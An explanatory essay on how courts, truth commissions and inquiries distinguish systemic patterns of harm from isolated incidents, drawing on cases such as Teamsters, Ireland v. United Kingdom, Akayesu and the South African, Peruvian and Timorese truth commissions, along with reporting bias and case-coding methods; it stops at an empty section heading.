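# How investigations identify systemic patterns of harm rather than isolated incidents

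## What makes harm a pattern

Most investigations of harm examine one event at a time. A pattern of harm is a set of similar incidents that recur more often than chance or separate causes would explain, and identifying one requires different evidence. Courts, truth commissions and human rights bodies have worked on this problem for decades, often in cases of violence by states and discrimination by employers. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now face it too, because a single AI model can fail in the same way in thousands of places at once.

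An American employment case shows how reviewing files one at a time can miss a pattern even when nobody makes a mistake. In 1971 the US government sued T.I.M.E.-D.C., a trucking company, for keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its line-driver jobs, the long-distance routes that paid better than city work. The trial court grouped the affected workers by the strength of the evidence for each. For 30 of them, there was convincing proof of discrimination and harm. Four more had probably been harmed, though there was no specific evidence of it. For over 300 others, the court had no evidence either way on whether the company had harmed them personally, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). An investigator reviewing those 300 files one at a time would rightly have closed them all for lack of proof. The evidence of a pattern was in the company-wide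 figures, which none of those files contained. Only eight of the company's 1,828 line drivers were Black, and it had hired all eight after the litigation began.

### Incident, pattern, systemic, systematic

An *incident* is a single event, at a particular time and place, in which someone was harmed or nearly harmed. Calling a set of incidents a *pattern* is a claim about how often they recur. Calling the harm *systemic* is a further claim that it recurs because of a shared rule, practice, design or incentive, whether or not anyone intended it. *Systematic* is a narrower term from international criminal law for conduct that is organised or follows a regular plan or practice.

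Investigators need separate proof to call harm widespread, systematic or systemic. Everyday usage blurs the last two terms, but people who draft findings professionally tend to distinguish them. The Asia Pacific Forum and Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Manual on Conducting a National Inquiry into Systemic Patterns of Human Rights Violations* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Brian Burdekin, a former Australian human rights commissioner, writes of "widespread, systematic and sometimes systemic discrimination." A panel of experts on the Northern Ireland conflict used the same three adjectives in 2024 when it accused the British government of a practice of impunity, according to the news site The Detail.

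Harm can be systemic without being intended or illegal. In the trucking case, the union contract's seniority rule caused systemic harm that nobody had planned. A line driver's seniority counted only his time as a line driver at one terminal, so a city driver who transferred lost his competitive seniority and started at the bottom of the list for routes and protection against layoffs. Because the company had kept the line jobs white, the line drivers with the longest service were all white, and the rule preserved their advantage. The US Supreme Court accepted all of this, but it also noted that the parties had negotiated the rule without any illegal purpose and that most of the workers it discouraged from transferring were white. It held the rule lawful because Congress had protected genuine seniority systems even where they perpetuated past discrimination.

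Harm can also be planned but rare. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1978) considered the treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland from 1971. Police there had used five interrogation techniques, including hooding and sleep deprivation, on fourteen people. No official document authorised the techniques, but an English intelligence centre had taught them orally to police officers at a seminar in April 1971. The Court concluded from the teaching and the fourteen cases that there was "accordingly a practice".

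### Three legal tests

The European Court of Human Rights defines a practice as an accumulation of "identical or analogous breaches" that are "sufficiently numerous and inter-connected" to form "a pattern or system" rather than isolated incidents or exceptions. The Court thought it inconceivable that a state's higher authorities could be unaware of such a practice, or at least that they could be entitled to be unaware of it. In principle, another state can also bring a complaint about the practice itself without waiting for each victim to exhaust the remedies in national courts.

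The European Court of Human Rights applied the definition place by place. At Palace Barracks, police violence in the autumn of 1971 recurred in one place and took similar forms, which made it a practice. At Ballykinler camp, soldiers and police forced some dozens of detainees to do painful exercises over a few days. The Court considered that a practice too, although it did not think the treatment severe enough to breach the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment. Elsewhere in Northern Ireland, the British authorities had paid compensation in a large number of cases and punished many members of the security forces. The Court inferred that individual violations must have occurred, but still found no practice, even though fourteen cases with a seminar behind them had been enough for one. The Court did not say whether the number of cases or the connection between them matters more,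 but connection seems to have mattered more on these facts.

American law emphasizes regularity. In *Teamsters* the government had to prove that discrimination was "the company's standard operating procedure -- the regular, rather than the unusual, practice", not just that isolated, accidental or sporadic acts had occurred. It had to prove this on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that the Strasbourg court required. The company objected that statistics alone can never prove such a practice. The US Supreme Court answered that the government had also presented witnesses, who described over 40 specific instances of discrimination and "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life". It added that statistics, like other evidence, can be rebutted.

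International criminal law has a third test, which determines when murder, torture, rape and other listed acts are crimes against humanity. Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, they must be "committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". *Widespread or systematic attack* collects appeal rulings from the UN tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and comes from the IRMCT, the body that took over their work. The rulings associate "widespread" with the attack's scale and number of victims, and "systematic" with the organisation of the acts and "the improbability of their random occurrence". The attack has to meet only one of these descriptions, and the individual acts need not meet either, so a single rape or killing can qualify if it was part of the attack.

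International courts disagree about whether an attack on civilians must follow a plan or policy to count as a crime against humanity. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held in its 2002 *Kunarac* appeal judgment that a policy or plan may be useful evidence of an attack but is not a legal element of the crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires multiple acts "pursuant to or in furtherance of a State or organizational policy". The court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) repeats the requirement, though the individual perpetrator need not know the plan's details. Thousands of similar assaults with no policy behind them could therefore count as a widespread attack under the ICTY's law but fall outside Article 7 of the Rome Statute, so a court's refusal to find a crime against humanity is weak evidence that no pattern existed.

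### The bodies that investigate

The United Nations (UN) defines a truth commission as an official, temporary, non-judicial body that investigates a pattern of abuses over a number of years (Gallen, 2023, *Investigating Historical-Structural Injustices*). A UN commission of inquiry is a temporary panel that a UN organ, often the Human Rights Council, appoints to establish the facts of alleged violations in a particular country or conflict. A criminal tribunal tries individuals and examines a pattern only as far as the charges require. In a national inquiry, a country's human rights institution investigates a systemic problem and invites the public to take part. A public inquiry is a temporary independent body that a government appoints under published terms of reference.

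An inquiry's terms of reference can exclude evidence before it hears any witnesses. Gallen describes an Irish inquiry into the Magdalene laundries, church-run institutions that confined women, whose mandate covered the state's involvement but not individual allegations of abuse. An Irish commission on child abuse examined only a sample of the allegations it received, and survivor groups objected that the sample gave a partial picture. An inquiry's format can also exclude evidence. The Asia Pacific Forum and Raoul Wallenberg Institute advise against holding a national inquiry where most of the evidence would have to be confidential, which rules out this method for much of what victims will describe only in private.

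### Counts, rates and missing reports

Suppose a prison service holds 10,000 people in a year and staff assault 120 of them. Comparable services have about 12 victims per 1,000 prisoners. These figures are all invented.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People held | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People assaulted | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Victims per 1,000 held | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Share of victims who report | 60% | 20% | 50% |
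| Reports received | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Reports per 1,000 held | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The people held are the *exposed population*, meaning everyone who could have suffered the harm. Dividing the count by this population gives the rate. The overall rate, 12 per 1,000, is the same as in comparable services, so an inspector who reads only that figure will look no further. Men make up three quarters of the victims, so an inspector who reads only the counts will conclude that assault is mainly a problem for men. *Disaggregation* means splitting the totals by sex, age, place or another trait. Disaggregating the rate by sex shows that a woman in this system is three times as likely as a man to be assaulted.

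That works only if the inspector knows about all 120 victims. In practice the inspector has only the reports, and the *reporting rate*, the share of harmed people whose harm reaches the investigator, differs between the sexes. Women here report one in five assaults, and men report three in five. When the inspector splits the 60 reports by sex and divides each count by the number of people of that sex held, the rates are identical. This is *selection bias*, error that arises because the cases seen differ from those not seen. Correcting it requires information from outside the 60 reports, such as a survey that also reaches the women who didn't report.

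Selection bias can also create a false difference between groups. If men and women were assaulted at the same rate but women reported twice as readily, the reports would show a twofold gap in risk that did not exist. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) start with a person who cannot tell whether a bad experience with a system was a one-off or part of something larger. Their method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the exposed population. To infer the group's relative risk of harm from this comparison, they have to assume a limit on how much more readily the group reports than the average.

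### Two errors and four questions

A higher standard of proof makes investigators less likely to declare a pattern that does not exist, but more likely to miss one that does. The Irish government told the European Court of Human Rights that the violence at Palace Barracks had gone on until June 1972. Only two of the cases before the Court dated from that year. The European Commission of Human Rights, which had gathered the evidence, heard witnesses on only sixteen "illustrative" cases, and relied on documents and written comments for a group that included both 1972 cases. The Court found the evidence insufficient and declined to collect more, partly because British preventive measures made a continuing practice look implausible. The Court may have been right, but the way the Commission had divided the cases left it with very little evidence for or against a continuing practice in 1972.

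Small numbers can easily produce false patterns. If the invented prison service were a tenth of its size, it would hold 100 women, and if staff assaulted three of them, the rate would still be 30 per 1,000. But even if the women's true risk were only the ordinary 12 per 1,000, there would be three or more victims by chance in about one year in eight. Somebody who checked twenty such services would expect to find two or three false patterns. Statisticians set thresholds to keep such false alarms rare.

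Four questions help with both errors, whatever the evidence: who is missing from it, what the denominator is, whether the cases share a cause, and what would show that there is no pattern.

Missing cases are the hardest of these to notice from the files alone. Burdekin lists people who never approach a human rights commission, including those prevented by disability or isolation and those who do not know the commission exists. Shame and fear keep others away, which partly explains why several truth commissions recorded so little sexual violence. The choice of cases can have a similar effect. The Irish government picked the sixteen illustrative cases at the Commission's request, so they could establish what had happened to sixteen people but not how common it was.

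The parties will often dispute which denominator to use. In *Hazelwood v. United States*, also from 1977, the US Supreme Court held that a school district's teaching staff should be compared with the qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. The UN tribunals likewise require judges to identify the attacked population before they ask whether an attack on it was widespread. A defendant before the Rwanda tribunal objected that the judges had treated the whole country as one crime scene. He argued that they should have asked whether the attacks in his own area, Gisenyi, were widespread or systematic by themselves. Under that test, the killings there might have looked like a local outbreak. The appeal judges rejected his argument in a ruling included in the IRMCT digest, because the local killings only had to be part of the larger attack.

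Similar harms are systemic when they share a cause, but suggestive facts may not be enough to prove that they do. The same police officers conducted interrogations in rotation at two centres, Palace Barracks and Girdwood Park. Ireland argued before the European Court of Human Rights that men who beat prisoners at one centre were unlikely to have behaved lawfully at the other. The judges saw some force in this argument but called it a presumption that could not be conclusive on its own.

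The trucking company made a serious argument that the apparent pattern was false. Its line drivers had been almost all white in July 1965, when the law against job discrimination took effect, and it said that its workforce had since shrunk and that few people had left. It argued that the 1971 figures therefore reflected hiring from before the law applied. The US Supreme Court agreed that this would be a forceful argument for an employer that had done virtually no hiring since the law took effect. The argument failed because the company had hired many new line drivers throughout those years, almost all of them white.

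## Testimony, and why inquiries missed sexual violence

Testimony is what victims and witnesses tell an investigator, in a private interview or at a public hearing. Truth commissions and UN inquiries rely heavily on it because governments rarely keep honest records of their own abuses. Enough testimony can show that the same acts recur in different places, or that several victims met the same perpetrator. But it can't show how common the acts were, because some people stay silent, and victims of sexual violence have more reasons than most to do so.

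South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission published figures on who spoke to it and about whom. It investigated killings, torture and other abuses committed from 1960 onwards under apartheid, the country's former system of racial rule. It held its first public hearing in April 1996 and presented its report to President Nelson Mandela in October 1998. The *TRC Final Report* (1998) records about 21,000 statements containing nearly 38,000 allegations of gross violations.

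### What the South African commission recorded

Several women told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission about their own rapes, although later accounts disagree about whether any did. The commission's chapter on women, *Special Hearing*, includes accounts from at least seven women and girls. Thandi Shezi said that four security policemen had raped her in detention after torturing her with electric shocks. A woman in Durban spoke from behind a screen about a gang rape by youths from an opposing political organisation. Lita Mazibuko had helped people cross the border illegally for the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and said that at least three of her comrades had raped her.

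The commission's staff coded 446 written statements as involving sexual abuse, about 2 per cent of the total. Over 140 cases mentioned rape explicitly. *Special Hearing on Women*, the official print edition of the chapter, has the same counts. Staff recorded the victim's sex in 398 of the 446 statements. Of those victims, 158 were women, so the other 240, or 60 per cent, must have been men. Yet nearly every account of sexual abuse in the chapter concerns a woman.

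The commission did record some sexual violence, but cases could drop out at each step from drafting the mandate to coding the files, and the 446 statements are what remained.

### A mandate that applied to everyone

The Act that governed the commission defined a gross violation of human rights as killing, abduction, torture or severe ill-treatment, or an attempt or order to commit one of these. The definition applied equally to men and women and named no sexual crime, so the commissioners had to decide where rape belonged. According to CSVR, a South African research centre on violence and reconciliation, they recognised sexual violations as a type of severe ill-treatment or as a method of torture. In their chapter on women, they wrote that they regarded rape as severe ill-treatment whatever the circumstances.

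The law therefore allowed interviewers to record rape but did not instruct them to look for it. A few years later, Sierra Leone's parliament required its truth commission to pay "special attention to the subject of sexual abuse". The Sierra Leone Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Volume Three B, Chapter Three* explains that the commissioners took this to mean special attention to the experiences of women and girls, because women were the overwhelming majority of victims.

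An inquiry can lose testimony if it starts interviewing before it has decided which harms its definition covers. Many South Africans wanted to report that attackers had burned down their homes. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission took months to decide that this could count as severe ill-treatment, and in the meantime its statement-takers turned people away. In some areas it could not get them back.

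### Women who spoke about men

The anthropologist Fiona Ross analysed the 204 testimonies she heard in the first five weeks of public hearings. Nearly six in ten witnesses were women, but more than three quarters of their testimonies were about abuses of men, and only 17 per cent were about abuses of women. Women speaking about their sons accounted for a quarter of all cases, and women speaking about their husbands or partners for another 11 per cent. Almost no men spoke about a wife or a sister.

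In the first week of hearings, the widows of the Cradock Four, community leaders assassinated in 1985, described their husbands' murders. Police had arrested and harassed each of the widows too, but the hearing did not take up their own stories. Even a perfectly accurate record of their testimony could have contained nothing about what police did to the women.

The imbalance persisted in the full set of statements. Published copies of the commission's report differ on the total, with 21,296 statements in one and 19,219 in another, but women made about 55 per cent of them in both. Dividing the number of women and men who spoke as victims by the number who made statements, using the second set of figures from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, gives these approximate shares:

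| Office that took the statement | Women who spoke as victims themselves | Men who spoke as victims themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Durban | 59% | 78% |
| Cape Town, East London and Johannesburg | 36% | 80% |
| All four offices | 50% | 79% |

Durban took about half of all the statements, and its figures make the national gap look smaller than it was elsewhere. Of the Durban women who spoke as victims, 96 per cent reported severe ill-treatment. Some of them were probably reporting burned homes, since the commission counted both arson and rape as severe ill-treatment. A rise in the number of women counted as direct victims is therefore weak evidence that an inquiry is hearing about sexual violence.

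A less troubling explanation for the gap is that the state killed and tortured far more men. The legal scholar Beth Goldblatt argued that women were less of a direct threat to the apartheid state, because men were expected to do the fighting and organising while women stayed in the private sphere. Some figures in the commission's chapter on women support her. Women were an estimated 12 per cent of the people detained under the state of emergency in 1986–87, and 14 per cent of those who told the commission of their own torture. If police tortured detained men and women at similar rates, the women seem to have reported torture about as readily as the men.

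This comparison is rough because it sets detainees from a single year against statements covering more than three decades. It also combines every kind of torture, which could hide a pattern in which women reported beatings fully and rapes hardly at all. And it leaves out attacks in homes and on the street, where women were not a small minority of those exposed. Goldblatt's explanation probably accounts for much of the gap in killings and torture, but it doesn't explain why the widows of the Cradock Four left out their own arrests.

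### An early warning and a partial response

Within weeks of the commission's first hearing, Goldblatt and Meintjes (1996) warned it that women were already emphasising men's experiences of violence over their own. Their submission, *Gender and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, grew out of a university workshop. They had interviewed women activists in depth and described what police had done to the women in detention, including assaults that caused miscarriages. They also asked the commission to count forced removals, arrests under the pass laws that restricted Black people's movement, and the break-up of families as severe ill-treatment.

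In response, the commission asked two commissioners, Yasmin Sooka and Glenda Wildschut, to advise on the submission, according to a text it adopted that the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center reproduces. It held two workshops with women's organisations and the media, and then special women's hearings in Cape Town, Durban and Johannesburg. By April 1997 it had also changed the form that its statement-takers used. In a new note, it observed that some women testify about relatives or friends although they have suffered abuses too, and asked them to describe what had happened to them personally.

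That note came a year after the first hearing, and it didn't mention sexual violence. A woman who followed it could have described her arrest and beating without saying that she had been raped.

The special hearings had a clearer effect. Most of the women who testified there spoke as direct victims, and some described sexual abuse for the first time. Their accounts also overlapped, which suggests shared practices in detention. Many women said interrogators used threats against their children to make them talk, or forced them to stand while menstruating and being tortured. One warrant officer appears in the accounts of several women, including a woman arrested by police in 1964 who is the first white woman known to have been physically tortured in detention. The similar methods and recurring perpetrator are evidence that the cases were connected. Investigators need such evidence to argue that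 harm is systemic, and they would not have found it in separate files about husbands and sons.

But the hearings had a selection bias of their own. Most of the speakers were political leaders and activists, who were more used to public speaking and had more support than most victims. Fatima Meer, an activist the government had twice banned from public life, made this point when she compared her position with that of people who became involved unwittingly. The commission held no women's hearing in the Eastern Cape, although prison treatment there was known to be particularly brutal, and it acknowledged that the omission could distort the picture.

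Many women had practical reasons to keep quiet. Jessie Duarte, an ANC politician, said that in the 1980s the liberation movements treated women who reported rape as having sold out to the system. Thandi Shezi's mother did not know her daughter had been raped until Shezi testified. Thenjiwe Mtintso, a former commander in the ANC's armed wing, had spoken openly about her experiences in a private interview for Goldblatt and Meintjes's research. She opened one of the women's hearings but declined to tell the same story in public.

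### From a statement to a finding

Fewer than one in ten people who made statements testified in public. Commission members chose these witnesses from the statements, looking for accounts from all sides of the conflict, the whole period, different parts of each region, and women as well as men. These criteria were reasonable for showing the public a broad picture, but they weren't designed to reveal a harm that few statements mentioned. Commission members also couldn't choose a woman to testify because of a rape she hadn't mentioned.

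The commission could have filled some gaps from the records that human rights groups had kept during apartheid. After much debate, it decided to use them only to corroborate statements, not to identify victims for reparations. A woman whom police had raped would therefore still have to come forward, even if an organisation already had a file on her case.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's categories also separated similar acts. Its coding frame for torture listed rape, threats of rape and forced nakedness under sexual abuse, but electric shocks to the genitals under electric shock and beatings of the genitals under beating. Goldblatt and Meintjes wrote that shocks to the genitals were commonplace for both men and women, so the figure of 446 probably leaves out many acts that a reader would call sexual torture, including many against men.

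Regional committee members then decided whether there was sufficient proof of a gross violation, and a national team checked a tenth of their decisions. They could reject a case for insufficient evidence or because the act seemed to have no political motive. Both grounds are difficult for rape victims to overcome. Khosi Dora Mkhize said that attackers had raped her in her home in 1987 and that she had never told anyone, not even the sister she suspected they had also raped. An investigator would have found little to corroborate her account. Another witness had tried to report repeated rapes to the police, and a judge had told her that she was lying, so the official record would have counted against her.

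Motive could be just as hard to establish. Kedibone Dube said that during an attack by Inkatha, a rival of the ANC, a man promised to take her to safety and then raped her in an empty house. The rape may have been an ordinary crime committed under cover of political violence, or it may have been part of the attack. Dube also said that other men had brought women to the same house, which makes the second more plausible. Investigators would need to compare several such statements to tell which it was, but the committee had to make a finding on each one.

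The commission's report devoted a separate chapter to women and acknowledged that some readers would see this as sidelining them. The article *Truth commissions and gender* criticises the separate chapter as one of several ad hoc measures, because the commission had neither built gender into all its work nor set up a unit to deal with it. In the chapter's last paragraph, the commissioners conceded that their definition of gross violations had caused "a blindness to the types of abuse predominantly experienced by women".

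The commission's definition covered rape, although that sentence is easy to misread as admitting otherwise. The definition excluded the abuses that Goldblatt and Meintjes had asked the commission to add, such as forced removals and the effects of the pass laws. The commissioners compared the result with reports on poverty, which affected women most. On women's silence, they separately conceded that the relatively few women whose experiences they had recorded must represent "many, many more". Elsewhere in the report, they found that the security forces had abused women in ways that exploited their vulnerabilities as women, including by rape and threats of rape, and that women in exile had been sexually abused by their comrades. These findings describe a pattern, although the commission had no way to determine how often the abuse occurred.

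### Peru and Timor-Leste

*Gendered truth?* observes that the South African approach became a model for later commissions. Two of them began their work on gender at an earlier stage of their inquiries. The mandate of Peru's truth commission (2001–2003) also did not name sexual violence, but the commissioners relied on international law to interpret it as including rape. They set up a small gender unit while interviewing was still under way. The unit prepared guidance for interviewers, and the commission held a public hearing on crimes against women. Its final report has one chapter on sexual violence against women and another on how the conflict affected women and men differently.

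The Peruvian commission collected about 17,000 testimonies and registered 538 cases of rape. It attributed most of them to state forces and concluded that in some areas rape by soldiers had been a widespread practice that their superiors tolerated. The South African commission had counted just over 140 cases that mentioned rape, although it collected more statements. The Peruvian commission's gender unit may explain some of this difference, but Peru's conflict was also very different, with soldiers stationed in rural communities for long periods. The counts alone can't show how much of the difference was due to better listening and how much to more rape.

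Only 11 of the 538 rape victims counted by Peru's truth commission were men. The political scientist Michele Leiby later recoded a sample of the testimonies, counting sexual torture, mutilation and humiliation as well as rape, and found many more male victims. The men had described these acts to the commission, but its staff had usually recorded them as torture. Training interviewers to ask women about rape would not have solved this problem, because it lay in how staff classified the testimony.

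Timor-Leste's Commission for Reception, Truth and Reconciliation investigated abuses between 1974 and 1999, most of them under Indonesian occupation. It planned for women's participation from the start. It sent both male and female statement-takers into each district, worked with a local women's organisation to interview survivors for a research project, and held a national hearing on women and the conflict in 2003. Its 2005 report, *Chega!*, documented 853 cases of rape, sexual slavery and other sexual violence, and attributed more than 90% of them to Indonesian forces and their auxiliaries.

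Women gave only about a fifth of Timor-Leste's roughly 7,700 statements, compared with more than half in South Africa. Yet the Timorese commission documented nearly twice as many cases of sexual violence as South Africa's. How much an inquiry learns about what happened to women evidently depends less on how many of them testify than on what they have a chance to say. As with Peru, though, part of the difference must come from the violence itself. Indonesian soldiers held some women in sexual slavery for months or years.

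The Timorese commissioners thought the true number was probably several times higher than 853, since some victims had died and others were afraid or ashamed to speak. They estimated that Indonesian forces had seriously abused thousands of women. This estimate was a judgement based on incomplete reports, whereas Peru's estimate of total deaths came from a statistical comparison of separate lists. The research project had interviewed women, so it did little to show how many men had suffered sexual violence.

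### Akayesu and the questions nobody had asked

A criminal court hears only the witnesses the parties call, and the charges determine most of the questions. At the UN tribunal for Rwanda, this nearly kept rape out of the first genocide trial. The defendant, Jean-Paul Akayesu, had been mayor of Taba, a commune where militias killed large numbers of Tutsi in 1994. When his trial opened in January 1997, the indictment contained no charge of sexual violence, although a UN special rapporteur had reported a year earlier that rape had been the rule during the genocide.

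A few weeks into the trial, a prosecution witness whom the court called J mentioned that militiamen had raped her six-year-old daughter. She said investigators hadn't asked her about it when they first interviewed her. Witness H later testified that militiamen had raped her and that she had seen them rape others near the communal office, where Akayesu worked. Navanethem Pillay, the only woman among the three judges, was one of those who questioned the witnesses. The prosecutors then investigated further, and in June 1997 they obtained permission to add charges of sexual violence. More women then testified about rapes at the office.

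In September 1998 the tribunal convicted Akayesu of genocide and of crimes against humanity, including rape. It was the first international court to hold that rape could be an act of genocide. The judges found that he had encouraged the rapes by his presence and his words, and that the rapes were part of the effort to destroy the Tutsi as a group. The evidence had been in Taba all along, but the original investigators missed it because they were looking for killings.

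Akayesu's lawyers suggested that prosecutors had amended the indictment because of public pressure. Women's rights groups had urged the tribunal to add the charges. The judges acknowledged the groups' interest but attributed the amendment to the spontaneous testimony of J and H. They also thought that the earlier lack of evidence might have been due partly to victims' shame and partly to insensitive investigation. The defence had a fair point about procedure, since an accused person should know the charges before trial. But much also depended on chance, because the trial record might have contained no mention of rape if J had kept to the questions she expected.

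### Who could afford to take part in Vancouver

British Columbia's Missing Women Commission of Inquiry examined why police had taken so long to catch Robert Pickton, a pig farmer who preyed on women from Vancouver's Downtown Eastside. Many of the women did sex work, and a disproportionate number were Indigenous. The provincial government appointed Wally Oppal, a former judge and attorney general, to lead the inquiry in 2010. Its terms of reference covered police investigations of the disappearances between January 1997 and February 2002, and prosecutors' 1998 decision to drop charges against Pickton for attacking a woman who survived.

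Those terms focused on police conduct. They left much less room to examine why so many women had been in danger for so long, or what violence the women had never reported because they expected the police to ignore it. Organisations that worked with women in the Downtown Eastside could have helped with both. Oppal allowed some of them to participate and recommended that the province pay for their lawyers. The government refused and funded only a lawyer for the victims' families, although public money also paid for the police forces' lawyers. Most of the organisations withdrew because they could not afford months of hearings.

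Oppal appointed independent lawyers to represent community and Indigenous interests, but one of them, Robyn Gervais, resigned in March 2012. She complained that the inquiry had spent most of its time on police witnesses and had heard too little from Indigenous people. Oppal still concluded in *Forsaken*, his report later that year, that systemic bias had contributed to the police failures. He could reach that conclusion largely from police files and testimony. But the inquiry would have needed the women's trust to find out how they had learned to avoid the police, and most of the groups that had that trust were no longer taking part.

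The province's position had some basis. Every additional party with a lawyer makes an inquiry longer and more expensive, and a commissioner can interview community members without giving organisations the right to cross-examine. But a funding decision that looks neutral can determine which evidence gets challenged. When police officers described how they had handled missing-person reports, they faced fewer people who knew how those reports had been received on the street.

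### Gender practice in UN inquiries

UN commissions of inquiry have tried to learn from these cases. Since the early 2010s, UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, and the organisation Justice Rapid Response have supplied many of them with gender advisers or investigators who specialise in sexual violence. An adviser can review the interview plan before the first witness speaks, which the South African commission did only halfway through its work. In guidance published in 2018, the UN human rights office tells investigators to consider gender at every stage, from interpreting the mandate to drafting recommendations.

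The International Protocol on the Documentation and Investigation of Sexual Violence in Conflict, which the British government first published in 2014, advises investigators to obtain informed consent, let witnesses tell their story in their own words and avoid making them repeat it to several organisations. The wording of questions also affects whether investigators can compare cases. If one interviewer asks what happened in detention and another asks whether guards raped the witness, an apparent difference between two prisons may only reflect the different questions.

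In structural analysis, investigators look beyond interviews to the laws, orders and social conditions that made the violence possible. In 2019 the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar published a separate report on sexual and gender-based violence that examined the military's record of impunity and the country's wider gender inequality. It also covered violence against men, boys and transgender people. This analysis can support a claim that harm is systemic, but it can also make the claim too easy to reach. Nearly every society has gender inequality, so investigators still have to show how it contributed to the particular attacks.

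Critics object that in practice "gender" is often reduced to sexual violence against women. South Africa's commission is an example. Goldblatt and Meintjes acknowledged in 1996 that men had also suffered sexual torture, but they left men's experience out because women's voices were the ones most often ignored, and they urged others to study it. Two years later, the figures in the commission's chapter on women implied 240 male victims, but the chapter contained almost no account of them. It also left most of the economic harms that Goldblatt and Meintjes had raised outside its definition. Their decision to leave men out was defensible as a correction, but an inquiry that does the same without the follow-up research will miss male victims.

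A harder objection is that a witness may choose silence. Ross argues in *An Acknowledged Failure* that the South African commission assumed women had a special responsibility to talk about sexual violence, and expected them to do so once it provided a safe space. Some women had other plans for their stories. Nomfundo Walaza, a psychologist who spoke at the opening of the Cape Town women's hearing, doubted the conventional view that talking heals, and warned that some women feared it would leave them more vulnerable. The Murad Code, a 2022 set of principles for people who collect survivors' accounts, centres on survivors' control over their own information.

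If Ross is right, investigators can't get all the missing testimony through better interviewing, and they shouldn't try. To learn how common rape was, they can use an anonymous survey or medical records, and leave a woman such as Mtintso free to decide where she tells her story. But they can't treat her refusal as evidence that nothing happened.

### A disputed finding in 2025

In March 2025 the UN commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel published a report on sexual and gender-based violence by Israeli forces since October 2023. It concluded that forced public stripping, threats of rape and sexual assault were part of the forces' "standard operating procedures" towards Palestinians. It also concluded that other acts, including rape and violence to the genitals, had taken place under explicit orders or with implicit encouragement from senior civilian and military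 leaders. The US Supreme Court's test in *Teamsters* happens to use the same phrase about procedure, but the commission applied a different standard of proof. It required reasonable grounds for its conclusions, which is less than a criminal conviction requires.

The commission interviewed victims and witnesses, some of whom spoke at two days of public hearings in Geneva, and used information from lawyers and civil society groups. It also examined photographs and videos, including some that soldiers had filmed and posted themselves. The images don't depend on a victim's willingness to testify, and many of them show men, whom interviews about sexual violence often miss. But soldiers choose what to film and post, so the images can't establish how often the acts occurred.

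Israel's mission in Geneva called the allegations unfounded and accused the UN commission of bias. It said that the armed forces have orders and policies that unequivocally prohibit such misconduct, and that their review procedures meet international standards. Written prohibitions are relevant evidence, but they don't rule out an unwritten practice. The judges in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* found an unwritten practice, but they knew about the training seminar behind it. The commission has had no comparable access to training, internal orders or disciplinary files because Israel has refused to cooperate. The commission's evidence of repeated, similar acts is therefore stronger than its evidence about who ordered or encouraged them.

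The same commission had faced a similar problem in June 2024, when it reported on the attack by Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups on 7 October 2023. It found patterns indicative of sexual violence against Israeli women in several places. It said it could not independently verify reports of rape, because it had no access to victims, witnesses and crime scenes and Israel had obstructed its work. It also did not find credible evidence that the attackers had received orders to commit sexual violence, so it drew no conclusion on that point. Hamas has denied that its fighters committed such acts.

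## Case files coded so that they can be compared

Nobody can compare several thousand testimonies from memory. One investigator may hear about an arrest in the south-west of a country while a colleague in the north-east interviews relatives who fled after it, and neither may learn that they are working on the same case. Ball, Spirer and Spirer (2000) give this example in *Making the Case*, a collection of papers by database specialists who had worked for truth commissions and similar bodies in four countries. The specialists' remedy was coding, in which staff read each narrative and fill in the same fields for every case so that a computer can count, sort and match the cases. The patterns that anyone can find later depend on the rules for filling in those fields.

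### Who did what to whom

The simplest way to store cases is a table with one row per victim, one column for the violation and one for the perpetrator. This doesn't work when a case involves several violations and perpetrators, such as when a soldier arrests a woman, two others torture her and a policeman threatens her sister. Patrick Ball, who began designing human rights databases in El Salvador in the early 1990s, built a different model around the question "Who did what to whom?", which became the title of his 1996 handbook.

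*A Definition of Database Design Standards for Human Rights Agencies* (Ball et al., 1994) describes a model in which people, acts and events have separate records. An act is one thing that a person or organisation did to another at a particular time, such as an arrest. An event is the group of acts that an investigator treats as one case. People are also separate from their roles, so a woman who suffered one violation and witnessed another has one record linked to both acts. Ball and five other designers wanted to improve on a set of standard forms on which an organisation could list everybody involved in an event but could not record who had suffered which act. HURIDOCS, the network that published the forms, later revised them with the designers' help. A group of women's organisations then adapted the new version to monitor violence against women, according to *HURIDOCS Events Standard Formats*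 (Dueck, Guzman and Verstappen, 2001).

A sample testimony in *Making the Case* shows why the links matter. A Guatemalan mother describes armed men who threatened to shoot into her house, broke in, beat her son and drove him away. She thinks she recognised some local policemen among them, and a neighbour later hears that they took her son to an army post. Coders would record three violations against the son: abuse of authority and illegal detention by the police, and disappearance by the police and the army together. They would also record the threat against the mother. A table with one row per case would list her only as the source, much as the widows of the Cradock Four appeared at South Africa's hearings.

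The opposite problem arises when several sources describe one killing. If a man's son, his widow, his priest, two newspapers and a forensic team all report his death, counting the reports would give six victims. Deleting five of the records would discard most of the evidence for his death. It would also remove the record of how many sources reported each victim. If victims from one ethnic group usually appear in only one source, the investigators are probably missing more of them altogether. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend two linked databases, one for everything the sources reported and one for what the organisation believes happened. Guatemala's truth commission merged interviews into cases before entering them in its database, and afterwards it had no stable count of the interviews it had conducted.

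### Definitions and counting rules

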